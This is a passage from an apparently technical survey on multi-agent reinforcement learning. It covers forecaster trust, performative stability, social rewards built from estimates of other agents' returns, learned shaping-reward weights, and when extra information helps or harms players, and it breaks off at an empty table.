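In these simulations, agents also stop trusting a forecaster that is often wrong. Each agent compares the forecast with its own estimate and updates its trust by Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent starts with 50% trust, the forecast gives a neighbour a 90% chance of cooperating, and the agent's own estimate is 80%. If the neighbour defects, trust falls to 33%. If the neighbour cooperates, trust rises only to 53%.

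Agents' trust in the predictor limits how long it can steer them with wrong forecasts. In one example, three agents stand in a line and each group needs two-thirds of its members to cooperate. Each end agent forms a group of two with the middle agent, so both must cooperate, while the middle agent's own group has three members and needs only two cooperators. If the middle agent expects both neighbours to cooperate, it will defect, and both end groups will fail. To get all three to cooperate, the predictor has to give the middle agent a misleading forecast, which lowers that agent's trust. For some discount factors, the best strategy for welfare is to let this trust fall and then restore it with a surprising but accurate prediction.

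### Whether the loop settles, and where

A stable predictor can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows by example. This happens because retraining ignores the predictor's influence on its data. The same gap between stable and best can exist in reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the agent's policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that repeated retraining had aimed only at stable policies, and it looks for the policy that performs best after the environment has responded.

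*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) extends performative stability to several agents. Agents are in a *performatively stable equilibrium* if none could gain by changing only its own policy, with the rewards and transitions held fixed at those produced by the current policies. A reward network refitted to the agents' behaviour also makes rewards depend on policies. If that network replaces the task reward, the equilibrium concerns only the learned reward, so the agents can be stable while doing badly at the task.

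Their results apply to Markov potential games, in which one function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. This function scores whole sets of policies, unlike a shaping potential Φ(s), which scores states. The simplest case is a team game with a shared reward. A stable equilibrium exists if the environment changes only gradually as the policies change. It is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the approximation becomes exact as the environment's response shrinks to zero. If only the rewards respond to the policies, the error is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so it grows tenfold when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

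Sahitaj and colleagues also prove that agents using independent policy-gradient methods get close to a stable equilibrium. The bound for the plain method includes an error that further training doesn't remove, while the bound for a variant called natural policy gradient shrinks to zero. Both bounds guarantee only that the agents come close at some point in training, which may not be the end. In tests on two games, stronger responses from the environment generally meant slower convergence. In one of the games, agents facing a strong response only got near an equilibrium and may have kept oscillating there.

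A refitted neural network can change abruptly, so the environment may not respond gradually. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allows the environment to respond in any way and considers a random mixture of the policies that the agents used during training. Mandal proves that several agents learning independently can always reach *local stability*, where no agent gains from changing its choices when the gains are weighted by how often the current policies visit each state. Local stability is weaker than *global stability*, where no agent gains from switching to any other policy.

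A two-player game shows the difference. Player 1 has to survive ten steps and chooses between two actions at each. One action is safe and the other fails 20% of the time. In half of the episodes, player 2 makes the first action safe for all ten steps, and in the other half it makes the second action safe. If player 1 chooses at random at every step, it survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Changing its choice at only one step doesn't help, because each action is safe equally often. But if it commits to the same action for all ten steps, it always survives in half of the episodes and survives 11% of the time in the other half, or about 55% overall.

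The oscillating agents in ARMS may have been in a similar position. An agent that takes one extra step along its path and then goes back to oscillating gains almost nothing, even though following the whole path would yield twice as much reward. With several agents, Mandal proves convergence to global stability only in Markov potential games whose response is gradual, and even then only up to a gap that grows with the strength of the response.

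## Rewards built from estimates of how others are doing

When every agent gains by taking more than its share, selfish learners can all end up with little. A designer can change such a game by giving each agent an extra reward that depends on how the others are doing. Because this bonus is added directly to the agent's reward, it can change the game's equilibria. If an agent has to estimate how the others are doing, any error in the estimate becomes an error in its objective.

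Most of the experiments use three games:

- **Escape Room.** Each of five agents can pull a lever, go to a door or stay put. Pulling the lever costs 1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and every agent at the door gets 10. The group does best with three agents at the lever and two at the door, for a total of 20 − 3 = 17.
- **Clean Up.** Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing as waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing.
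- **Commons Harvest.** Apples regrow only near other apples, so eating the last one in a patch destroys the patch. In most versions, agents can also fire a beam that costs the shooter 1 and the target 50.

### Three social terms

Agents rarely earn rewards on the same step, so a comparison of single steps would say little about who is ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore measured how well agent j is doing by a running sum of its task rewards:

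xⱼ(t) = γλxⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, makes old rewards fade faster. In the table, x̄ is the average of this sum over the other agents, N is the number of agents, and [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column is for an agent with a sum of 4 and two partners with sums of 8 and 2, using w = 1, φ = 45°, a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| Social term | Formula | Example |
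|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | w·x̄ | 5 |
| Fixed self-other ratio | w(xᵢ cos φ + x̄ sin φ) | 6.4 |
| Inequity aversion | −a/(N − 1) · Σ[xⱼ − xᵢ]₊ − b/(N − 1) · Σ[xᵢ − xⱼ]₊ | −2.5 |

A benevolent agent's reward rises whenever the others' rewards do. A fixed-ratio reward uses an angle φ to set how much the others' rewards count, from not at all at 0° to as much as the agent's own at 45°. Inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning less than the others (weight a) and for earning more (weight b).

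Hughes and colleagues gave agents the true sums of everyone's rewards. In Clean Up, the penalty for being ahead led two of the five agents to clean consistently. In Commons Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, and one agent with this penalty was enough, because it fired its beam at agents that took too much. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the social reward, so even an accurate signal can fail if it arrives late.

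Reward shaping can also go wrong when it uses true rewards instead of estimates. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents in a version of Commons Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under a version of the fixed ratio, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners because this narrowed the gap.

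To address this, they rescaled each agent's sum by the lowest and highest values it had reached so far. They also let each agent read these sums only for agents it could see, and get older sums for the rest from those agents. These two changes, together with a separate social weight for each type of agent, led to more cooperation. But the main experiments changed all three at once, so they don't show how much the second-hand sums reduced cooperation.

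### Judging others by one's own rewards

Outside a simulation, an agent usually can't read another agent's rewards. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) reports an early test of whether estimates could replace them. One agent tried to maximise the sum of its own reward and a second agent's. The second agent earned almost as much when the first had to reconstruct its values as when the first received them directly.

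*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) proposed estimating how another agent is doing without asking it. The learner imagines that the two have swapped places and uses its own past experience to value the imagined situation. *EMOTE* (2023) also used the learner's own rewards as a reference, and found that inferred rewards on the wrong scale gave poor estimates of the social reward.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, applied the idea to all three social terms. During training, each agent receives the other agents' observations and actions but not their rewards. It then does the following:

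1. It fits a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation.
2. It applies this model to another agent's observations and action, which estimates what it would have earned in that agent's place.
3. It adds up these estimates in a running sum for each agent and puts the sums into the social term.

If all agents earn rewards for the same events, step 2 estimates the other agent's actual reward. The model also needs examples of rewarded moves, but an agent that only cleans soon has no recent experience of eating apples. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moves and continues to train the model on them.

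#### In the reward or in the policy update

With *self-referenced reward*, the agent adds the social term to its task reward. A bad estimate then affects both its policy and its critic.

*Self-referenced advantage* leaves the reward and the critic alone. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if things went better than expected afterwards, and the agent normally scores this by its own results. Here it also scores the others' results, using its own reward model and its own critic on their observations. The score for another agent's move is built from errors of the form

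r̂ⱼ + γV(o′ⱼ) − V(oⱼ),

where r̂ⱼ is the estimated reward, and oⱼ and o′ⱼ are agent j's observations before and after the move. Suppose an agent leaves an apple uneaten. Its own score is −0.5, and the others' scores average 0.4. With a benevolence weight of 2, the combined score is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the agent becomes more likely to leave apples.

This works less well for inequity aversion. In the policy update, being ahead only shifts weight from the agent's own score to the others' scores. It never reduces the agent's reward, so the agent has little reason to stop being ahead.

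#### Looking ahead

A running sum records only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river has a low sum even if apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a look-ahead, which adds the critic's value for the other agent's next observation to that agent's sum. They multiplied the value by (1 − γ)/(1 − γλ) to put it on the same scale as the sum. With γ = 0.99 and γλ = 0.95, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a running sum of 20 and a value of 100, and multiplying the value by 0.2 reduces it to 20.

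An earlier study, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), used Clean Up and Commons Harvest to compare social rewards based on other agents' past rewards with those based on their expected future returns. Using expected returns generally led to lower and less stable performance, probably because the agents first had to learn good value estimates.

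### Estimates against true rewards

Mohamed and colleagues compared their agents with agents that received the others' true rewards as the oracle signal. They tuned each method separately, then trained it eight more times with new random seeds. The table gives the average task return per episode for the whole group and for its poorest agent. Escape Room and Clean Up had five agents, and Commons Harvest had seven.

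| Social term and signal | Escape Room, group | Clean Up, group | Clean Up, poorest | Commons Harvest, group | Commons Harvest, poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolence, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Benevolence, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 8.5 |
| Fixed ratio, true rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
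| Fixed ratio, estimates in the policy update | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates in the reward with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |

In Escape Room, agents without a social term never learned to open the door, while the best agents with estimates did as well as those with true rewards. When Mohamed and colleagues put benevolence in the reward without a look-ahead, the group using estimates earned 0. An agent with true rewards can see the benefit of the lever as soon as anyone else gets through the door, but a self-referenced agent must first get through itself, because its reward model otherwise has no example of the reward of 10.

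#### Why estimates did well in Clean Up

The most direct comparison in Clean Up is between benevolent agents that all have the social term in the reward and no look-ahead. The two methods then differ mainly in whether agents estimate the others' rewards or are given the true ones. Agents with estimates earned 1,512 and agents with true rewards earned 1,530, so estimating led to only about 1% less reward. The gap is probably small because eating an apple is easy to recognise and every agent has done it.

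In both of these groups, the poorest agent got nothing, because some agents specialised in cleaning while others ate. Moving the estimates to the policy update raised the poorest agent's return to 83 but lowered the total to 1,286. The estimates were still of the same kind, so the fairer result came from changing where they entered training.

Inequity-averse agents earned more with estimates of others' rewards than with the true rewards (1,353 compared with 964), and those using estimates shared the cleaning almost equally. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten look too far ahead of one that is cleaning. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, agents given true rewards stopped eating altogether, so tuning selected a weak penalty.

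But an accurate estimate shows the same gap as the true reward, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The look-ahead is a more likely explanation. It doubled the return of the agents with estimates, which implies that without it they earned roughly 680, less than the agents with true rewards. The study has no result for true rewards with a look-ahead in the full-view game.

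Results for other group sizes are inconclusive. With three agents, those with true rewards earned 820 and those with estimates earned 664. With seven, agents with estimates earned 1,069 even without the look-ahead, while agents with true rewards earned 345. However, tuning had given those two groups of seven different penalties, so they differed in more than the source of their rewards.

The look-ahead lowered rewards when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map. In Clean Up, adding it reduced what inequity-averse agents earned from 573 to 0 with true rewards, and from 111 to 0 with estimates. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the critic now had to estimate another agent's future rewards from a part of the map it hadn't learned to value. Benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update still earned about 1,280, compared with about 1,900 with true rewards.

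#### Why they fell short in Commons Harvest

The reward model was weakest in Commons Harvest. Separate image networks learned too slowly there, so each agent used a small model on top of features from its policy network, which had not been trained to recognise rewards. The beam's penalty of 50 made this worse because the model learns by reducing squared error, so missing one penalty counts as much as missing 2,500 apples.

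Benevolent agents with estimates in the policy update still learned some restraint, earning 416, about twice as much as agents without a social term, and eating their apples about four times later on average. Benevolent agents whose reward included others' true rewards earned 657. The gap reflects both the quality of the estimates and where they are used. When Mohamed and colleagues put the estimates in the reward too, the average fell to −1,604 and varied enormously between runs. Only beam fights can produce losses of that size.

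Most of the group gained little from the higher total with true rewards, because one agent earned about 560 of the 657. A control that only rescaled each agent's own reward, without using information about the others, earned a total of 302, with 31 for the lowest-earning agent. Some of the improvement over plain learning may therefore not depend on information about others.

With inequity aversion, agents given the others' true rewards could see at every step who was ahead and had an incentive to fire at them, which led to the average of −1,935. Agents given estimates had a weaker penalty for being behind and kept harvesting.

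#### Who pulls the lever

In Escape Room, the successful groups settled into fixed roles, with the same three agents losing 1 in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues added a record of every agent's estimated past returns, which reduces an agent's reward for new gains if it has been ahead of the others. With inequity aversion, the worst-off agent's return rose from −1 to 1.27, while the group's total fell from 17 to 13.1.

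That loss came from poor coordination, and better estimates wouldn't have recovered it. In a test with benevolent agents, replacing the private ledgers with a shared record of true returns left the total at about 13.5. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, so exactly three of the five did so in only 18% of episodes.

### When agents value things differently

Self-reference can't recover another agent's reward if the two agents have different reward functions. Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild case in Clean Up, where two of the five agents received a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. The other three agents underestimate what these two gain from apples, and these two overestimate what the other three gain.

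The agents with estimates still shared more evenly than those with true rewards. The poorest agent earned 101 with estimates and 1 with true rewards under benevolence, 121 and 16 under the fixed ratio, and 224 and 117 under inequity aversion. But even the agents with true rewards didn't adjust for the difference in values. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest and ended with about twice the return under every method, so the test can't show what agents lose by not knowing those values.

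In some games this ignorance could help. In the version of Commons Harvest where agents get different rewards per apple, an agent that gets 0.5 and assumes the others do too would see no gap in rewards if they all ate equally fast. It would then have no reason to attack the agents that get more. Rescaling each agent's rewards is meant to have a similar effect.

Estimating how other agents are doing is harder when they earn rewards for different events. A robot that only delivers parcels can't learn from its own experience how much another robot values a free charging point. It could try to infer the other robot's rewards from how that robot behaves, but the same behaviour can fit several reward functions. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that this ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how altruistic each agent is, unless it sees the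 agents in more than one group.

### A single estimate or a distribution

A reward model trained on squared error predicts an average. This is enough for benevolence, which depends only on the average, but not for inequity aversion, as Mohamed and colleagues note.

Suppose an agent has 5 and its only partner has either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The agent can't tell which, so its model predicts 5. Let the penalty weights be 1 for being behind and 0.5 for being ahead.

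| Partner has | Gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 behind | 5 |
| 0 | 5 ahead | 2.5 |
| Average of the two true penalties | | 3.75 |
| 5, the mean estimate | None | 0 |

The agent would give up none of its own reward to guarantee its partner 5 instead, although this would remove an average penalty of 3.75. The penalty computed from a mean estimate is never larger than the average penalty, because being ahead in one case doesn't make up for being behind in another. The two penalties are equal if the agent is behind in every case or ahead in every case.

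Random errors in the estimate have the opposite effect. If the agent and its partner both have 5, but the agent's estimate for the partner is 3 or 7 with equal probability, the agent receives an average penalty of 1.5 even though there is no gap.

One way to avoid the first problem is to keep the whole distribution of possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had earlier proposed rewarding an agent in this way. In their basic set-up, the learner finishes its task before the others act. It has a list of possible value functions V for the others, each with a probability P(V), and on reaching a final state s′ it receives

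w₁r + γw₂ Σ P(V)V(s′),

where r is its own task reward and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much it cares about itself and others.

The proposal includes two alternatives to the expected value. One uses the lowest value that any function on the list gives to s′. The other caps V(s′) at V(s₀), the value of the initial state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for helping them.

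The three rules can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has to leave a shared key for the next worker, who has a 90% chance of using the front door and a 10% chance of using the back door. The values are the worker's returns.

| Where the agent leaves the key | Front door | Back door | Expected value | Worst case | Counting harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the front door | −10 | −60 | **−15** | −60 | −22.2 |
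| In the middle | −20 | −20 | −20 | **−20** | −21 |
| Where it was | −18 | −30 | −19.2 | −30 | **−19.2** |

If the back door's true probability is 30% but the forecast is 10%, the expected-value rule still leaves the key by the front door. The worker then gets −25 on average, but would have got −20 with the key in the middle. The worst-case rule doesn't depend on the probabilities, but a very unlikely possibility can determine its choice, and it doesn't protect against possibilities missing from the list.

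Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested a version in which the second agent acts at the same time, following a fixed policy. Both agents needed the same key to finish a task. With w₁ = 1 and a low w₂, the learner kept the key, earning −24 while the second agent got −123. Returning the key reduced the learner's reward by 1 and raised the second agent's by 90, so the learner returned it once w₂ exceeded 1/90, or about 0.011. If the learner had underestimated the benefit by half, the threshold would have been about 0.022, and its choice would have been the same for most values of w₂.

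When w₂ exceeded 1, the learner let the second agent use the key first. This lowered the learner's total by 8 and raised the second agent's by 8, so even a small error could change the learner's decision when w₂ was near 1. The group's total was −58 in either case.

These experiments gave the learner correct information about the other agent. The paper doesn't explain how to obtain a realistic distribution, and it acknowledges that a wrong one could make a harmful policy look considerate. It also notes that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

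### Learning a group objective from rankings

A designer can also judge the whole group's result instead of estimating how each agent is doing. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* presents a method for this called MARP. After each episode, a program scores the group on a social metric. A shared reward model then learns from pairs of episodes, much as SORS learns from pairs of trajectories, and pairs with a larger difference in score count more. The agents train on the learned reward alone, so this is reward replacement. Although the metric describes the whole group, the model calculates each reward from only one agent's local observation and action.

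The paper tested MARP with five agents in a version of Commons Harvest where the beam removes its target from the game for a while. It used four metrics:

- **Efficiency** is the group's total reward per step.
- **Equality** is 1 if all agents earn the same and falls as their returns diverge.
- **Sustainability** is the average time at which agents collect their rewards.
- **Peace** is the share of time that agents spend in the game and not removed by a beam.

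A designer can also multiply metrics, such as total earnings and equality. If five agents earn 20 each, their total is 100 and their equality is 1, so the product is 100. If one agent earns 120 and the others earn nothing, the total is higher, but equality is 0.2 and the product is only 24.

The reward model could be trained in two ways. *Joint-Episode* training compares the summed rewards of all the agents in two episodes. *Local-Trajectory* training compares individual agents' trajectories, and each trajectory gets the label of its episode, which makes some labels misleading. If one agent strips the map and four show restraint, all five trajectories may count as examples of bad behaviour.

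The learned rewards reflected this difference. After Joint-Episode training for efficiency, the model gave less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, a distinction that keeps patches alive. The Local-Trajectory model showed no significant effect like this. Even so, neither model consistently led to better agent behavior.

PPO agents trained on the ordinary apple reward got stuck over-harvesting, but agents trained for efficiency with either version did not. MARP's store of past episodes may have helped, because it can keep examples of restraint from before the apples ran out.

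Equality steadily declined when Local-Trajectory agents trained for efficiency alone. Training for the product of efficiency and equality kept equality high in both versions, although the agents first went through a worse period of over-harvesting. Combining efficiency with sustainability or peace also improved the added metric, and the paper reports no loss of efficiency in any of these combinations. Each result averages five runs.

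This evidence comes from one game with identical agents. The rankings came from exact calculations of each metric, so the experiments tested how well a model can turn correct judgements of a group into rewards for individuals. They didn't test the effect of wrong judgements, which would occur if people ranked the episodes. They also didn't compare MARP with agents that received the true metric as their reward, so it isn't clear how much the learned model's errors reduced return.

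## Whether an estimate is better than none

In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents that received everyone's true rewards did far worse than agents that knew nothing about the others. This is surprising, because a simple argument suggests that an estimate can't hurt. An agent will use a good estimate, and it will ignore a bad one and be no worse off than before. The argument rests on three premises:

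1. The agent is free to ignore the estimate.
2. The agent can tell how good the estimate is.
3. Nobody else behaves differently because the agent has it.

All three can hold for a single decision-maker who treats the estimate as information, but they often fail for agents that learn together from shaping rewards.

### Information that an agent can ignore

Suppose rubble blocks one of two corridors, each equally likely to be blocked. A robot earns 10 for entering the open corridor, 0 for entering the blocked one, and 6 for taking a detour. Without further information, entering either corridor earns 5 on average, so the robot takes the detour.

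Now the robot receives a forecast of which corridor is open. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, the robot follows it and earns 8 on average. If it is right 55% of the time, following it would earn only 5.5, so the robot ignores it and still earns 6. A forecast that is right 20% of the time is as useful as the first one, because the robot can do the opposite. As long as the robot knows the forecast's accuracy, it never averages less than 6.

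Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, generalises this. One signal is a *garbling* of another if we can produce it by adding noise to the other, without looking at the true state. For example, reversing the 80% forecast a quarter of the time gives a forecast that is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that signal B is a garbling of signal A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker finds A at least as good as B, whatever their prior beliefs or the decision.

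A garbling can't be better than the original signal, because a robot with the 80% forecast could add the noise itself and achieve anything that a robot with the 65% forecast can. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the harder converse, that if B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better than A for some decision. Pure noise is a garbling of every signal, so any signal is at least as good as none.

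The theorem doesn't rank forecasts by accuracy. Suppose a second forecaster always says "right" when the right corridor is open, but says "left" only half the time when the left one is open. It is correct 75% of the time and earns the robot 7.5, less than the 80% forecast does. But if entering the blocked corridor carries a penalty of 100 and the detour earns 0, following the 80% forecast would earn 8 − 20 = −12, so the robot always takes the detour. With the second forecaster, the robot can safely go left whenever the forecast is "left", which happens a quarter of the time, and take the detour otherwise, earning 2.5 on average.

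#### Why a bonus is different

*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) gives two relevant conditions. The decision-maker must choose the best action for each possible signal, and the loss must not depend on the signal. A robot that follows every forecast violates the first condition. It earns 5.5 with the 55% forecast, less than it would by taking the detour.

A direct bonus violates the other condition, because the forecast becomes part of the reward. Suppose the robot gets an extra 3 for entering the corridor that the forecast names. If the forecast is right with probability p, following it appears to be worth 10p + 3, while the detour is worth 6. The robot therefore follows any forecast that is right more than 30% of the time, although following earns more task reward than the detour only above 60%. At 55%, following appears to be worth 8.5, so the robot gives up the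 detour and its expected task reward drops from 6 to 5.5.

Potential-based shaping and using the forecast as an input both avoid this problem. But even a worthless input can slow learning, because a forecast with two possible values doubles the number of situations in the robot's Q-table.

### Learning how far to trust a shaping reward

Blackwell's decision-maker knows how reliable its signal is, but a learning agent has to find out. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, gave the agent a way to do this by learning a weight for the shaping reward in each situation:

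r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a)f(s, a)

Here r is the task reward, f is a given shaping reward and z is the learned weight. A weight of zero removes the shaping reward, and a negative weight reverses it. Training alternates between two levels. The lower level improves the policy on the combined reward r̃, and the upper level adjusts the weights so that the resulting policy earns more task reward.

Suppose a slightly higher weight would make the next policy update raise an action's probability by 0.01. If that action yields 2 less task return than the alternative, the expected return would fall by 0.02, so the upper level lowers the weight. Hu and colleagues tested three ways of estimating this effect. One gives the weights to the policy as an input. Another traces their effect through the latest policy update, and the third also includes earlier updates.

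#### Tests with harmful shaping

They tested the method on a single agent that balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. The task reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. When the shaping reward encouraged the right movements, the learned weights stayed positive. In the version of the task with a fixed set of actions, ordinary PPO levelled off at 170 steps, while the shaped agents got close to 200.

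Hu and colleagues then penalised the agent for bringing the pole closer to upright. Agents that received this penalty directly never learned to balance well. When the methods learned weights for the penalty, the average weight became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. In the version with continuous actions, two of the three methods reached about 180 steps, close to the result without shaping, and the third reached 130. New agents that used the learned weights from the start did better than PPO without shaping.

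Learned weights were less successful when the shaping rewards were random. In the version with a fixed set of actions, all three methods reached about 150 steps, which was worse than the 170 PPO reached without shaping. Hu and colleagues point out that random shaping rewards can be opposite in similar situations, which makes it harder to learn the right weights.

A single weight for the whole task worked best when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Separate weights did better when the reward was helpful if the pole leaned right but harmful if it leaned left, though they require task feedback from more situations.

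#### How much task feedback this takes

If every episode in a batch earns zero task reward, the estimated effect of changing a weight is zero too. The weights stay at their initial value of 1, and the agent follows the shaping reward in full, whether it is good or bad. The pole task avoids this problem because an unskilled agent soon drops the pole, and the time it takes to fall shows which actions were better.

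A forecast could be more useful when the task reward is sparser, but it is also harder to check. If a shaping reward doubles an agent's success rate from one in five to two in five, we need about 40 episodes with the shaping reward and 40 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. For the team of four agents that succeeds by chance once in 625 tries, detecting the same doubling takes about 7,500 episodes with the shaping reward and 7,500 without it.

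This is even harder when an agent's partners are also learning. In the stag hunt, a bonus for hunting stag lowers an agent's task reward while its partner hunts hare, so the weight on the bonus may fall to zero. If the partner later switches to stag, the agent has to relearn the weight. Bahrpeyma says that even for a single agent, the relationship between how fast a shaping reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

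#### Keeping the estimate in a separate policy

*Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) keeps the task reward separate from *assistance rewards*, which are extra rewards meant to encourage useful experience. In MATE, its method for teams, each agent has a policy trained on the task reward, a separate policy for each assistance reward, and a controller that chooses which policy acts at each step. All the policies learn from the same experience.

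Only the task reward trains the controller, so if a misleading assistance reward produces a bad policy, the controller can learn not to use it. The assistance reward can be on any scale because the method never adds it to the task reward. Yang and colleagues show that the method converges to the optimal policy with tabular Q-learning. Its main drawback is the extra training, since two assistance rewards require four policies per agent, including the controller.

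MATE was tested in a StarCraft battle with three marines, where the team earned a task reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. The assistance reward counted only damage to the enemy, so it gave agents no reason to protect themselves. Teams trained on this reward alone, or on its sum with the task reward, won about half their battles. The task reward alone was too sparse for a team to learn a good policy. Teams trained with MATE won close to 100% of their battles.

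*Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, trains two policies per agent and limits how far they differ.

The damage reward was biased but still very useful, because a policy that wins half its battles gives the controller plenty of wins and losses to learn from. If no policy ever won, the controller would have no basis for choosing between them. The test used only one assistance reward, so it doesn't show how misleading such a reward can be before MATE fails.

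### When knowing more leaves everyone worse off

An agent may be worse off with a forecast even if it knows the forecast's exact accuracy and can ignore it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game by Bassan and colleagues in which this happens. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 names a colour, and player 2 hears it before naming one. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

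Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel compare the game where neither player sees the card with the game where both do. The table adds three other cases.

| Who sees the card | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | $3 | $3 |
| Both players | $2 | $2 |
| Player 2 only | $1 | $4 |
| Player 1 only, and player 2 doesn't know this | $6 | $0 |
| Player 1 only, and player 2 knows this | $2 | $2 |

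When neither player sees the card, player 2 names the opposite colour, and each player wins $6 half the time. When both see it, they both name the true colour and get $2 each. Showing the card only to player 1 is just as bad for both if player 2 knows that player 1 has seen it, because player 2 then copies player 1's answer.

Player 1 can't get back to $3 by ignoring the card and guessing at random. Player 2 still believes that player 1 knows the answer and copies the guess, so each gets $2.

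A less accurate forecast can be better for player 1 than a more accurate one. If the forecast is right 60% of the time and player 1 follows it, player 2 gets $2.40 on average by naming the opposite colour and $2 by copying. Player 2 therefore names the opposite colour, and player 1 averages $3.60. If the forecast is right 80% of the time, naming the opposite colour would earn player 2 only $1.20 on average, so player 2 copies and player 1 gets $2. Player 1's average payoff rises with accuracy until the forecast is right two thirds of the time, and then drops from $4 to $2.

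If the players are learning agents, player 2 can learn this by trial and error. Suppose player 1 starts to see the card after both have learned to play without it. At first player 2 keeps naming the opposite colour, so player 1 gets $6. Once player 2 has learned to copy player 1, both get $2. The information would therefore double player 1's payoff in a short experiment but cut it by a third in a longer one.

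In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. If only one player's information improves, and the others don't learn of the change, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium. This is why player 1 does so well by seeing the card in secret. However, such a secret is hard to keep when agents train together for a long time, because they can learn from each other's behaviour.

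#### Games where information is safe

Information can hurt players in many games besides the card game. In 1990, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir studied games in which players prefer to give up relevant information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) proves that the marginal value of information can be negative in almost every game, unless we restrict how the game may change. In an example from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), a player who faces a well-informed opponent switches to a safe action, and both end up with nothing.

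Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that extra information can't lower a player's equilibrium payoff in two-player zero-sum games. A better forecast of the attacker's moves therefore wouldn't lower the defender's equilibrium payoff in Littman's soccer game.

*Positive value of information in games* identifies another safe case, in which the same outcome is best for every player. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no player does better in any equilibrium with less information. Team games with a shared reward satisfy this condition. But the result doesn't ensure that learners reach the best equilibrium. In a stag hunt, for example, both players do best when they hunt stag together, but they can still get stuck hunting hare.

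Information can also do harm by arriving before people have made an agreement. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) is the classic work on how public information can remove the chance to insure. Suppose two farmers face a year that is equally likely to be wet or dry. One will harvest 100 if it is wet and nothing if it is dry, and the other the reverse. If each values a harvest at its square root, agreeing in advance to split the total gives each a value of √50, or about 7.1. If a perfect forecast arrives first, the farmer who expects 100 has no reason to share, so each farmer's expected value before the forecast is half of √100, or 5.

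### When everyone hears the same forecast

A shared forecast can do harm even when nobody uses it against anyone else. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a large group in which each agent picks a number and wants it to be close to both an unknown true value and the others' numbers. The parameter r, between 0 and 1, sets how much matching the others matters. One agent's gain from being closer to the others is another's loss, so the group's welfare depends only on how close the agents' numbers are to the true value.

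Each agent has a private estimate and also sees a public forecast. Let α be the precision of the public forecast, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, and let β be the precision of each private estimate. In equilibrium, an agent gives the public forecast a weight of

α / [α + (1 − r)β],

and the average squared distance from the true value is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]².

If the agents cared only about the true value, r would be 0 and they would weight the two sources by their precision. But everyone sees the public forecast, so it also helps an agent predict what the others will choose. So the agents rely on it too much, and its error moves all of them in the same direction.

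The table uses r = 0.75 and β = 16. The last column shows the loss if agents weighted the sources only by their precision.

| Precision of public forecast | Weight in equilibrium | Loss in equilibrium | Loss with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
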